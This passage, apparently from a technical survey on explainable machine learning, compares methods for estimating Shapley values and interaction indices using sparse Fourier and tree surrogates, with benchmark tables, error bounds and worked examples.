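Zhou, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs*, borrow their approach from the design of experiments. They treat each player as a factor with two levels, present and absent, and the output $f(S)$ as the result of an experimental run. A full factorial design would run all $2^d$ combinations, while a fractional design runs only a carefully chosen subset. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that this reduces the number of runs but leaves some higher-order interactions unestimated.

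The drawback comes from aliasing, which also makes coefficients collide in SPEX. SPEX uses more coalitions to separate them, whereas the factorial design relies on some of the coefficients being zero.

With $d$ players, the method of Zhou and colleagues uses fewer than $4d^2-4$ coalitions and returns the exact Shapley values under certain conditions, mainly that interactions of order five and above are zero. Even-order interactions cancel, so only single players and triples remain. For 101 players, the method uses fewer than 40,800 coalitions, which is too few to estimate each of the 166,650 triples separately. Separate estimates are unnecessary because triples affect a player's Shapley value only through the sum of the coefficients of all triples that contain the player.

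The factorial design therefore relies on interactions being low order but does not require them to be sparse, since every triple could have a large coefficient. If fifth-order interactions are present, they can alias with the terms the method estimates, and repeating the same runs does not remove the error. Zhou and colleagues offer a correction for this bias, which uses additional coalitions in a number proportional to $d^2$.

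Another way to deal with aliasing is to randomize the design. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) assigns random labels and random signs to the players, so that the contributions of coefficients aliased with the target average to zero over repeated designs. This turns the bias into variance, and the estimate is unbiased without any limit on the interaction order. With $B$ evaluations, the expected squared error of a coefficient is at most $2/(B-6)$ times the energy of the coefficients that can alias with it. However, CUBE estimates single Fourier coefficients, so it gives Banzhaf values, not Shapley values.

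### The benchmark at 100 evaluations per player

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on the two neural networks and six boosted-tree models whose spectra they had estimated, again with 30 explained predictions each. All the methods in the table except the factorial design used paired samples of roughly $100d$ coalitions. The table shows mean squared errors of the Shapley values, which can be compared only within a row because the outputs have different scales. A dash means the benchmark has no result for the method at this budget.

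| Value function | Players | Evaluations | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, all triples | Factorial design | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ | $8.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ | $3.8\times10^{-5}$ | $5.3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ |
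| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $4.0\times10^{-5}$ | $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | – | – | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| CG60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | – | – | $6.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| NHANES (health) | 79 | 5,864 | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | – | – | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | $7.5\times10^{-1}$ | – | – | $1.3\times10^{-1}$ |

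LeverageSHAP is the natural baseline because it is OddSHAP without interactions. Adding interactions reduced the error by a factor of 7.6 on Cancer, 16 on IL60, 4 on CG60, 11 on NHANES, 6 on Crime and almost 700 on Estate. The improvement was smaller for the neural networks, at 1.7 for DistilBERT and 2.7 for the vision transformer. On both networks, RegressionMSR, which corrects a tree surrogate instead of refitting its terms, was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP.

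PolySHAP with all triples does not improve the regression on DistilBERT, probably because the triples add too much variance. Its regression has 378 odd-order coefficients for 720 pairs, which by the rule of thumb roughly doubles the variance, so the triples would have to remove more than half of the misfit to reduce the error. OddSHAP's regression has only 144 coefficients, which raise the variance by about a quarter, and they can include interactions of order five and above. Selecting interactions clearly helps here, although the gain is modest.

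On Cancer, a regression with all triples has 4,525 coefficients, about twice the number of evaluations, so the sample cannot determine them. OddSHAP fits about 230 terms instead. On Estate, there are enough evaluations to include every triple, and doing so gives a slightly lower error than OddSHAP's selection. When the interactions are of low order and few enough to include them all, there is no need to search for the most important ones.

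Of the four methods, the factorial design is the most accurate on Cancer, where its error is less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. It is the least accurate on both networks, which have substantial energy above order four. On DistilBERT, its error is about 20 times LeverageSHAP's. The bias correction reduced the error on the vision transformer by a factor of about eight but increased it on almost all the other functions.

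Fumagalli and colleagues write that the factorial design outperforms OddSHAP on Estate, Cancer, IL60 and CG60 at equivalent budgets. Their own results at $100d$ support this for Cancer but not for Estate, where OddSHAP has lower mean and median errors. For 60 players, the design can require up to about 14,400 evaluations, so its advantage on IL60 and CG60 applies only at budgets far above $100d$. At such budgets, it competes strongly on tree models without assuming that interactions are sparse.

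### How many interactions to include

Fumagalli and colleagues also fitted regressions with about 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 terms and compared each with LeverageSHAP at the same budget of 10,000 evaluations. With about 1,000 terms, the error was at least six times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every value function, and 62 times lower on Cancer. They left Estate out of the chart because its improvements were too large to fit.

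With too many terms, the error rose again. The largest setting has 5,000 coefficients for 5,000 pairs, so the regression can fit nearly every observation and has no data left to average out the noise. The paper calls this overfitting. Interactions improved the estimates more at 20,000 evaluations than at smaller budgets, because a larger sample can support more terms.

For DistilBERT, this experiment provides little evidence about practical use. A text of 14 tokens has 16,384 coalitions, so a sample of 10,000 covers 61% of them, and evaluating the other 6,384 would give the exact Shapley values without regression. With 1,440 evaluations, or 9% of the coalitions, the error fell only by a factor of 1.7.

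The 1,000 terms for DistilBERT are also hard to call sparse or low-order. They make up about an eighth of all odd interactions, and at least 622 of them must have order five or higher, because 14 players have only 378 odd interactions of order one or three. For the crime data, the improvement does depend on finding a few useful interactions among many, since 1,000 terms are a tiny fraction of the 166,650 triples and 10,000 evaluations are a negligible fraction of the coalitions.

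Two further experiments help separate the effect of the interactions from that of the sampling. With unpaired samples, Fumagalli and colleagues obtained the least accurate estimates when the regression included only odd terms, because the even part of the function stays in the outputs as noise that no coefficients can fit. With paired samples, adding even terms made the estimates slightly less accurate, because they took the place of odd interactions.

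OddSHAP was stable when the screening trees had a maximum depth of five or more, but it lost accuracy with shallower trees. Trees of depth two cannot contain an interaction among three players, so they give OddSHAP no interactions to add to the regression. The number of trees mattered less than their depth, provided there were enough to detect the higher-order interactions.

### Trees that explain trees

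The benchmark favors OddSHAP because six of the eight value functions come from boosted trees, which OddSHAP also uses to choose its interactions. If we mask some of a tree's features, its output is a decision tree over coalitions, or an ensemble of such trees if we average over background rows. OddSHAP's boosted trees could therefore, in principle, represent such a value function exactly.

*PolySHAP* makes the same point about RegressionMSR, which has an "inherent advantage" on tabular problems because those problems all use tree-based models. OddSHAP has less of this advantage because it re-estimates the coefficients without the trees. But it still needs the trees to find the right sets, which they do best when a high-order interaction with a large coefficient has subsets that also have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues found such a hierarchy in DistilBERT and CLIP, but nobody has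 measured it for most models.

The two neural networks would be a fairer test, but they have the fewest players apart from Estate. Measuring the error requires exact Shapley values, and for a neural network that means evaluating every coalition. For trees, TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values even with 101 features. The benchmark therefore has no neural network with more than 16 players, although a method that selects interactions would be most useful with more players. The results also don't cover language models like Llama, whose value functions are further from additive than DistilBERT's.

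Time is a smaller concern. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated models that take between 0.001 and 1 second per evaluation, and included the time to fit the trees and solve the regression. OddSHAP kept its lead even for the fastest models. When each evaluation takes a second, the fitting time hardly matters, but 10,000 evaluations in sequence take almost three hours.

### When only a few players matter

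An older line of work relies on sparsity among the players instead of their interactions. Lin, Zhang and colleagues wanted to find the training examples responsible for a particular prediction in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments* (2022). With 50,000 training examples, even the additive regression has 50,000 coefficients, and each observation requires training a model. They assumed that only $k$ of the $N$ examples have nonzero values, and used a LASSO to find them.

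Their method draws a probability $p$ and then includes each example with that probability. If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, every coalition size is equally likely, and an example's average marginal contribution is its Shapley value. The regression encodes an example as $1/p$ if it is present and $-1/(1-p)$ if it is absent, up to a common factor. This scaling makes the variables uncorrelated and weights each value of $p$ correctly, so the coefficients of the best linear fit are proportional to the average marginal contributions.

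The scaled variables become arbitrarily large when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, so Lin and colleagues draw $p$ only between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, which introduces a small bias. If the Shapley values are sparse and adding data never lowers the output, a number of training runs proportional to $k\log N$ is enough to reach a given total error. The best earlier bound under the same assumptions was proportional to $N\log\log N$.

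One test used a copy of CIFAR-10 with 50 manipulated images among its 50,000 training images, and about 12,500 models trained on random subsets. For a misclassified example, 97% of the images the method flagged were manipulated, and it found 54% of all the manipulated images. Ordinary regression would not have had a unique solution, because there were fewer models than training images.

Lin and colleagues also estimated Shapley values on simulated data and on a small set of handwritten digits, some of them manipulated. Their LASSO had the lowest error when the sample was small. On the digits, KernelSHAP was slightly better with more than 50 training runs per example, probably because the true values were only approximately sparse. Another version of KernelSHAP first used a LASSO to discard players, then ran the regression on the rest. It became less accurate as the sample grew because it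 had discarded one of the manipulated examples. OddSHAP avoids this problem by keeping all single players in the regression, but its regression needs at least as many evaluations as players.

Sparsity among players and sparsity among interactions are different properties. A function that depends on only ten of 50,000 players can have 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients but only ten non-zero Shapley values. An additive function in which all 50,000 players matter has no interactions, but the LASSO has no advantage there because all the Shapley values are non-zero. A high $R^2$ for a sparse Fourier surrogate therefore does not mean that we can estimate the Shapley values with $k\log N$ evaluations for some small $k$.

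### Choosing coalitions as the results come in

All the estimators so far choose their coalitions without regard to which players turn out to matter. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses them adaptively. After an initial sample, it repeatedly evaluates the complementary pair of coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It calculates that uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution over possible value functions.

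The model assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar outputs. For every player $j$ who belongs to one of two coalitions but not the other, it multiplies the covariance of their outputs by a factor $\beta_j$ between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. Expanding this product in parity functions shows what the assumption means for the spectrum. The Fourier coefficients are independent, and adding player $j$ to a set multiplies the expected energy of its coefficient by

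$$\frac{1-\beta_j}{1+\beta_j}.$$

For example, if $\beta_j=0.8$ for every player, each additional player in an interaction reduces its expected energy by a factor of nine. High-order interactions are therefore small in expectation, but the model does not rule them out or restrict the function to a few terms. If $\beta_j$ is close to 1, player $j$ has almost no expected effect, so the model can represent functions that depend mainly on a few players.

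Like OddSHAP, ShapleyOG models only the odd part of the function. Rundel and colleagues prove that, with paired samples and the same fitted parameters, this gives the same distribution of Shapley values as modeling the whole function, but from half as many observations. Together with other efficiency improvements, this change cuts the overhead of their earlier adaptive method by a factor of up to 1,634.

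In their experiments, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP for the same total computing time when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For faster models or larger budgets, the time spent choosing coalitions can outweigh the benefit. ShapleyOG changes both the surrogate and the choice of coalitions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes. The results do show that an estimator can outperform OddSHAP without selecting a sparse set of interactions.

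## Does a faithful sparse surrogate guarantee accurate Shapley values?

A sparse surrogate can predict the model on new masks with an $R^2$ of almost 1 and still give a feature's Shapley value the wrong sign. This is a risk of reporting the surrogate's own Shapley values, though doing so would be simpler than OddSHAP's approach. OddSHAP uses trees to choose interactions and then estimates them again in a regression with the Shapley weights.

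### A surrogate that is wrong on one coalition

Suppose there are 20 players, and let $g(S)=a|S|$ with $a=2/\sqrt{20}\approx0.447$. This additive function has variance 1 over random coalitions and only 21 non-zero Fourier coefficients. The value function $f$ equals $g$ on every coalition except the one that lacks only player 1, where $f$ is higher by 20.

A surrogate equal to $g$ is exact on all but one of the 1,048,576 coalitions. Its mean squared error is $20^2/2^{20}\approx0.0004$, so its $R^2$ is about 0.9996. A test on 10,000 random coalitions has a 1% chance of including the one where the surrogate is wrong, and otherwise shows a perfect fit.

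The surrogate gives player 1 a Shapley value of 0.447. In $f$, however, the marginal contribution of player 1 to the other 19 players is lower by 20, and this contribution has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley formula. The correct value is therefore

$$\phi_1(f)=0.447-\frac{20}{20}=-0.553.$$

The other players each gain 1/19. The surrogate's Shapley values still add up to the correct total because the surrogate is exact on the empty and full coalitions, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

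Uniformly random masks almost never keep nearly all of the input, but the Shapley value gives such masks a large weight. The Banzhaf value weights all masks equally, so the same marginal contribution counts for 1/524,288 instead of 1/20, and the Banzhaf value of player 1 changes by only 0.00004. A high $R^2$ does guarantee accurate Banzhaf values. Each is $-2$ times a first-order Fourier coefficient, so its error is at most twice the surrogate's root mean squared error.

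The spike changes every Fourier coefficient by about 0.00002, which is too little for any sparse method to detect. But the changes all have the same sign for the 262,144 sets of odd order that contain player 1, and the Shapley formula adds them up to produce the error of 1.

### How large the error can be

Let $D(T)=F(T)-\hat F(T)$ be the errors in the surrogate's Fourier coefficients. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the Fourier formula for Shapley values gives

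$$|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(\hat f)|\le2\Bigl(\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\|T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac1{|T|^2}\Bigr)^{1/2}\Bigl(\sum_TD(T)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The last factor is the root mean squared error, which is about 0.02 in the example. The factor before it, including the 2, is about 105 for 20 players, so the Shapley error could be as large as 2.1. If the surrogate's error has no interactions above order four, we can leave the higher orders out of the first sum. The factor then falls to 8.9 and the largest possible error to 0.17.

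Morales proves a similar bound for surrogates of the predictor. The bound implies that Shapley values change continuously as terms are dropped, but its constant sums the contributions of all the omitted terms. For 20 binary features with equally likely values and a surrogate that keeps only low-order terms, the constant is about 74. It is larger if the explained input has unusual values. When a binary feature takes a value that occurs in only 1% of the data, every omitted term with that feature contributes about ten times as much to the constant.

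Morales tested the approach on a neural network that predicts strokes from the records of 4,795 patients, using a surrogate with interactions up to order three. In most age groups, the surrogate's feature rankings were similar to KernelSHAP's. The comparison used absolute Shapley values averaged within each age group, and these averages can match even when the values for individual patients differ.

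The worst case requires the errors in many coefficients to add up instead of cancelling. If the omitted interactions are all triples, with equal energy and random signs, the typical error in a Shapley value is only $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/(3d)}$ standard deviations of $f$, where $\varepsilon=1-R^2$. For 20 players and an $R^2$ of 0.95, this is about 0.06. Sparse surrogates may therefore often give accurate Shapley values, but we cannot tell when they do from $R^2$ on uniform masks.

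### Conditions that exclude the spike

Smoothness is one such condition. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so if adding a player never changes the surrogate's error $f-\hat f$ by more than $L$, each of the surrogate's Shapley values is within $L$ of the true value. In the example, adding player 1 to the other 19 changes the error by 20. The condition must also hold for nearly complete inputs, so a test on half-masked inputs cannot establish it.

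We can also measure the fit differently, by drawing test masks so that every coalition size from 1 to $d-1$ is equally likely. The faulty coalition then comes up once in 380 draws, and the $R^2$ of the surrogate falls from 0.9996 to about 0.86. If a surrogate is exact on the empty and full coalitions, the error in each Shapley value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-1)}{d}\Bigl(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}\Bigr)}$$

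times the root mean squared error on these masks. This factor is 2.6 for 20 players and 3.2 for 100. With uniform masks, the corresponding factors are 77 and about $1.6\times10^{13}$.

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues measure $R^2$ on uniformly sampled masks. Their results are evidence that sparse surrogates predict the model's output well when about half the input is masked, but for inputs of 100 words or more, they do not usefully bound the error in the Shapley values.

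### Uncorrected surrogates in the benchmark

More model calls do not necessarily help. If we evaluate all 1,048,576 coalitions in the example and keep the 21 largest Fourier coefficients, the surrogate is still almost exactly $g$, and the Shapley value of player 1 is still off by 1. Fumagalli and colleagues call this misspecification bias. If the value function is outside the surrogate's class, the estimates may not approach the correct values even with an unlimited budget. An additive regression is also misspecified here, but it returns the correct Shapley values from the same data because it uses the Shapley weights and matches the value function on the empty and full coalitions.

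The OddSHAP benchmark includes two uncorrected surrogates. FourierSHAP uses a sparse Fourier representation. The plain tree proxy reports the Shapley values of an ensemble of boosted trees directly, which is equivalent to using ProxySPEX with all its Fourier terms. The table compares the mean squared errors of both at about 100 evaluations per player with those of LeverageSHAP, the additive regression; RegressionMSR, which adds a correction to the trees; and MSR, which applies the same kind of correction without a surrogate.

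| Value function | LeverageSHAP | FourierSHAP | Trees alone | RegressionMSR | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ | $1.9\times10^{-2}$ | $3.6\times10^{-4}$ | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| Vision transformer | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4.9\times10^{-3}$ | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Estate | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.0\times10^{-2}$ | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.8\times10^{-2}$ |
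| Cancer | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $7.7\times10^{-2}$ | $4.2\times10^{-4}$ | $3.0\times10^{-4}$ | $2.2\times10^{-2}$ |
| IL60 | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | $4.1\times10^{-3}$ | $4.9\times10^{-5}$ | $9.7\times10^{-6}$ | $3.5\times10^{-3}$ |
| CG60 | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $8.5\times10^{-3}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | $7.6\times10^{-5}$ | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ |
| NHANES | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-1}$ | $7.0\times10^{-4}$ | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-2}$ |
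| Crime | $7.5\times10^{-1}$ | $1.9\times10^{2}$ | $5.3$ | $5.6\times10^{-1}$ | $3.6\times10^{1}$ |

FourierSHAP has an average rank of 9.12, the worst of the eleven methods tested. Its error is about 90 to 2,400 times that of LeverageSHAP, and higher than that of MSR on every value function.

The plain trees are much more accurate than FourierSHAP, but on seven of the eight functions they are less accurate than LeverageSHAP. On DistilBERT, their error is almost five times LeverageSHAP's. An additive function usually predicts masked outputs less accurately than trees do, yet here it gives more accurate Shapley values.

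Misspecification is probably not the whole explanation. Six of the value functions come from boosted trees, so another tree ensemble could in principle represent them exactly, yet the plain trees still lose on five of them. Much of their error there probably comes from fitting a complicated function to a limited sample. Uniform masks don't explain the losses either, because the benchmark draws every coalition size with equal probability.

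Uncorrected trees can still be useful when the budget is very small. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per player, but less accurate with larger budgets. With so few evaluations, sampling noise can matter more than persistent bias.

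### Was FourierSHAP tested fairly?

Gorji and colleagues designed FourierSHAP to explain many predictions with one transform, but the benchmark gives each explanation its own budget of 1,440 to 11,126 evaluations and does not count any savings from reusing the transform.

The original method also samples differently, since its sparse transform chooses its own inputs so that the coefficients collide in a controlled way. Fumagalli and colleagues write that they evaluated all the methods that allow flexible budgets on coalitions drawn by size. If those methods include FourierSHAP, they must have replaced or changed its first step. The ranking is therefore evidence against using a sparse Fourier fit for single explanations at these budgets, but it provides little evidence about the original method.

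In their own experiments, Gorji and colleagues measured accuracy by the $R^2$ between estimated Shapley values and reference values, which they obtained by running KernelSHAP with more and more samples until the results converged. For two neural networks, FourierSHAP was more accurate and 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLIFT, a method that needs access to the network's internal activations. It was more accurate than FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to output Shapley values, in three of four settings. Keeping more Fourier coefficients made the estimates more accurate but slower to compute, and for the tree ensembles the transform eventually reproduced the model perfectly.

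These results are consistent with the benchmark, because the two studies use different standards of accuracy. An $R^2$ of 0.99 between estimated and reference values leaves an error of 1% of their variance. In Witter and colleagues' experiments, KernelSHAP's squared error averaged 0.09% of the squared size of the Shapley values at 40 evaluations per player. A method accurate enough to explain thousands of predictions quickly can still come last in such a benchmark.

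### Correcting the surrogate

RegressionMSR, the method of Witter and colleagues, keeps the surrogate and estimates what it has missed. Because Shapley values are linear,

$$\phi_i(f)=\phi_i(\hat f)+\phi_i(f-\hat f).$$

The first term is exact and needs no further model calls. The second is the Shapley value of the surrogate's error, which RegressionMSR estimates by sampling. Let $c_i(S)$ be the weight of $f(S)$ in the Shapley value of player $i$, positive if $S$ contains $i$ and negative if not, and let $q(S)$ be the probability of drawing $S$. With $m$ sampled coalitions, the estimate is

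$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i(\hat f)+\frac1m\sum_{\text{sampled }S}\bigl[f(S)-\hat f(S)\bigr]\frac{c_i(S)}{q(S)}.$$

Each sampled coalition contributes to the estimate for every player, hence the name MSR, for maximum sample reuse. Without a surrogate, the variance of MSR depends on the squared outputs $f(S)^2$, which can be large even if no player matters much. With a surrogate fitted on separate data, the variance for independent draws is

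$$\frac1m\Bigl(\sum_S\frac{c_i(S)^2}{q(S)}\bigl[f(S)-\hat f(S)\bigr]^2-\phi_i(f-\hat f)^2\Bigr).$$

If the outputs are around 10 and the surrogate is typically off by 0.5, the main term is about 400 times smaller than without a surrogate. A sparse surrogate that fits well therefore improves the estimate, and one that fits poorly increases the variance without biasing the result.

In the example with the spike, the reliability of the correction depends on how coalitions are sampled. With 2,000 draws and all sizes from 1 to 19 equally likely, the faulty coalition appears about five times, and each appearance lowers the estimate for player 1 by 0.19. The average correction is exactly −1, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With 2,000 uniform masks, the average correction is also −1, but this is useless in practice because most runs miss the faulty coalition and give a correction of zero, while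 about one run in 500 gives a correction of −524.

The estimate is unbiased only if the coalitions used to correct the surrogate were not also used to fit it. Trees fit their training data closely, so a correction based on their errors on those coalitions is too small. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, fit the trees to nine, correct the result on the tenth, repeat this for each part, and average the ten results. Using the same coalitions for both steps is 2.6 to 9.9 times faster and returns the exact values once every coalition is in the sample, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large. For an additive surrogate fitted with the Shapley weights, reusing the coalitions makes the correction exactly zero, and RegressionMSR reduces to LeverageSHAP.

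Witter and colleagues prove an error bound for the split version with $k$ parts. With at least $k^2d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ independent draws, the total squared error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of the squared errors of the worst of the $k$ surrogates. The number of Fourier coefficients does not appear in the bound, so sparsity helps only by making a good surrogate easier to find. The bound is loose at practical budgets. For $d=20$ players, $k=10$ parts and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it requires 200,000 draws.

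### How much the correction helps

In the OddSHAP benchmark, correcting the trees reduced the mean error on all eight value functions, by a factor of about 12 on DistilBERT but only 1.4 on Cancer. RegressionMSR, which applies this correction, beat LeverageSHAP on six of the eight, though its error on Cancer was still about nine times that of LeverageSHAP. The correction removes the bias in principle, but with a few thousand evaluations it remains noisy when the trees fit poorly.

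Witter and colleagues tested their method, RegressionMSR, on eight tabular datasets with 40 evaluations per player. The average squared error, relative to the size of the Shapley values, was $1.35\times10^{-4}$ for RegressionMSR with trees, $4.57\times10^{-4}$ for LeverageSHAP, $8.76\times10^{-4}$ for KernelSHAP and $1.48\times10^{-3}$ for permutation sampling. RegressionMSR was more accurate than LeverageSHAP on seven datasets and slightly less accurate on the eighth, which contains house prices.

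The explained models for the larger datasets were random forests, which favors a tree surrogate. But for datasets with fewer than 30 features, Witter and colleagues explained neural networks and computed the correct Shapley values by enumeration. On one of these, census incomes, the corrected trees' error was about 31 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, so the advantage also appears when the explained model is a neural network. At small budgets, however, the corrected trees were less accurate than KernelSHAP.

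*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests the correction on 32 further tabular datasets and finds that it improves estimates of Shapley values, but not always of higher-order interactions. The paper also proves that, when all coalition sizes are equally likely and outputs are bounded, the variance of the MSR estimate of a Shapley value grows at most logarithmically with the number of players. The error bound for masks drawn by size grows just as slowly.

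Unlike $R^2$, the correction also tests whether the surrogate's own Shapley values are accurate. If the correction is large compared with its standard error, they are wrong. A small correction is reassuring only if the sample includes enough very small and very large coalitions.

### Accurate Shapley values can predict masked outputs badly

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the additive surrogate made from Shapley values, $f(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$, often had a negative $R^2$, so Butler and colleagues compare ProxySPEX with a LASSO instead. The surrogate's $R^2$ can be negative even if the Shapley values are exact.

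Orthogonality shows why. Let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over all coalitions, $\beta_i$ the Banzhaf values and $W_k$ the energy at order $k$. The mean squared error of the additive surrogate is

$$\Bigl(\frac{f(\emptyset)+f([d])}2-\bar f\Bigr)^2+\frac14\sum_i(\phi_i-\beta_i)^2+\sum_{k\ge2}W_k.$$

The last term is the error of the best additive surrogate, which uses the Banzhaf values. The middle term comes from using Shapley values instead. The first term arises because the surrogate's average output is midway between the model's outputs for the empty and full inputs, which may differ from the model's average output on half-masked inputs. If these averages differ by two standard deviations of $f$, the surrogate's $R^2$ is at most −3, however accurate the Shapley values are.

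Most of this gap comes from the Shapley surrogate having the wrong average, not from how it divides credit among the players. For the AND of three features, adding a constant to correct the average raises the surrogate's $R^2$ from −19/21 to 8/21, close to the 9/21 of the best additive surrogate.

In the spike example, the additive function that best predicts the model is not the one with the correct Shapley values. The function $g$ has an $R^2$ of 0.9996 but the wrong Shapley values. The additive function with the correct values, −0.553 for player 1 and 0.5 for each of the others, has an $R^2$ of only 0.74. For predicting the model on half-masked inputs, $g$ is the better choice, even though it gives player 1 the wrong sign.

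## Does sparsity also help to estimate interaction indices?

Shapley values give each word a single score, so they cannot show that "never" and "fails" matter as a pair. Interaction indices also score sets of players, such as pairs of words. Sparsity could help more with interaction indices than with Shapley values, because there are far more scores to estimate and most of them may be close to zero.

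### Interactions averaged over coalitions

For two players $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $T$ that contains neither, the quantity

$$\Delta_{\{i,j\}}f(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$$

is the effect of adding both players, minus the effects of adding each one alone. For a larger set $S$, the same pattern of alternating signs gives a sum $\Delta_Sf(T)$ of $2^{|S|}$ outputs. The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_Sf(T)$ with every size of $T$ equally likely, and the Banzhaf interaction index averages it with every $T$ equally likely:

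$$\phi_S=\sum_{T\subseteq[d]\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_Sf(T),\qquad \beta_S=\frac1{2^{d-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq[d]\setminus S}\Delta_Sf(T).$$

For a single player, these are the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

Parity functions make both averages easy to compute. As with Banzhaf values, adding a member of $R$ to $T$ changes $\chi_R(T)$ by $-2\chi_R(T)$. Doing this for every member of $S$ gives $\Delta_S\chi_R(T)=(-2)^{|S|}\chi_R(T)$ if $S$ is a subset of $R$, and zero otherwise. It remains to average $\chi_R(T)$ over $T$. With equal weights, the average is zero unless $R=S$. To make all sizes equally likely, we can draw a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 and include each player with that probability. With $u=|R|-|S|$, the average is then $\int_0^1(1-2p)^u\,dp$, which is $1/(u+1)$ for even $u$ and zero for odd $u$. Therefore

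$$\beta_S=(-2)^{|S|}F(S),\qquad \phi_S=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{\substack{R\supseteq S\\ |R|-|S|\ \text{even}}}\frac{F(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

Kang and colleagues give the same formulas.

Banzhaf interactions are rescaled Fourier coefficients, so a function with 200 non-zero Fourier coefficients has at most 200 non-zero Banzhaf interactions. Pairwise Shapley interactions depend only on even-order coefficients, which OddSHAP discards.

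### The AND of three features, scored by pairs

In the AND of three features, each pair has a Fourier coefficient of 1/8, so its Banzhaf interaction is $4\cdot\frac18=\frac12$. Its Shapley interaction is also 1/2, because the triple has odd order and does not contribute. We can check this from the definition. Adding features 1 and 2 together has an effect of 0 if feature 3 is absent and 1 if it is present, which average to 1/2. For pairs, the two indices can differ only if the function has interactions of order four or higher.

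The Shapley interactions do not add up to the output of 1. As Tsai and colleagues point out, the scores of the single features already add up to 1, so the scores of the larger sets would have to sum to zero, and they generally do not. The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms determine a unique score for each single feature but not for interactions.

Tsai and colleagues therefore define their index, Faith-Shap, by regression. They fit a sum of AND functions of order at most $\ell$ to $f$ with the Shapley weights, requiring the sum to match $f$ on the empty and full coalitions, and use the fitted coefficients as the scores. For the AND of three features and $\ell=2$, let $a$ be the score of each feature and $b$ that of each pair. Matching $f$ on the full coalition requires $3a+3b=1$, and minimizing $3a^2+3(2a+b)^2$ under this constraint gives $a=-1/6$ and $b=1/2$. The Shapley–Taylor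 index also satisfies efficiency, but Tsai and colleagues object that it favors interactions of the highest allowed order.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | The triple | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 13/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, $\ell=2$ | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, $\ell=2$ | −1/6 | 1/2 | – | 1 |

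Faith-Shap scores depend on $\ell$. Each of the three features gets 1/3 for $\ell=1$ and −1/6 for $\ell=2$. For $\ell=3$, each gets 0 because the triple gets all the credit.

### Thousands of scores from the same sample

A game with 100 players has 100 Shapley values, but 4,950 interaction indices for pairs and 161,700 for triples. Direct sampling therefore leaves few evaluations for each index. Permutation sampling, for example, can update a set's score only when its members are consecutive in the random order, which happens in 2% of orders for a given pair and 1 in 1,650 for a given triple.

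Kang and colleagues estimated the Shapley–Taylor index with a more efficient sampling method, but it did not finish within thirty minutes on HotpotQA and DROP, even for pairwise interactions. Butler and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison with ProxySPEX because listing every interaction was infeasible for their inputs.

Estimating interactions by regression also takes more model calls. The argument that extra terms leave the Shapley values correct extends to Faith-Shap, but only if the regression includes every set of up to $\ell$ players. With 100 players, that requires 5,050 terms for $\ell = 2$ and 166,750 for $\ell = 3$. At OddSHAP's ratio of one term per ten evaluations, the regression needs about 50,000 and 1.7 million model calls, respectively. If only a few hundred interactions matter and we can find them, we need far fewer calls.

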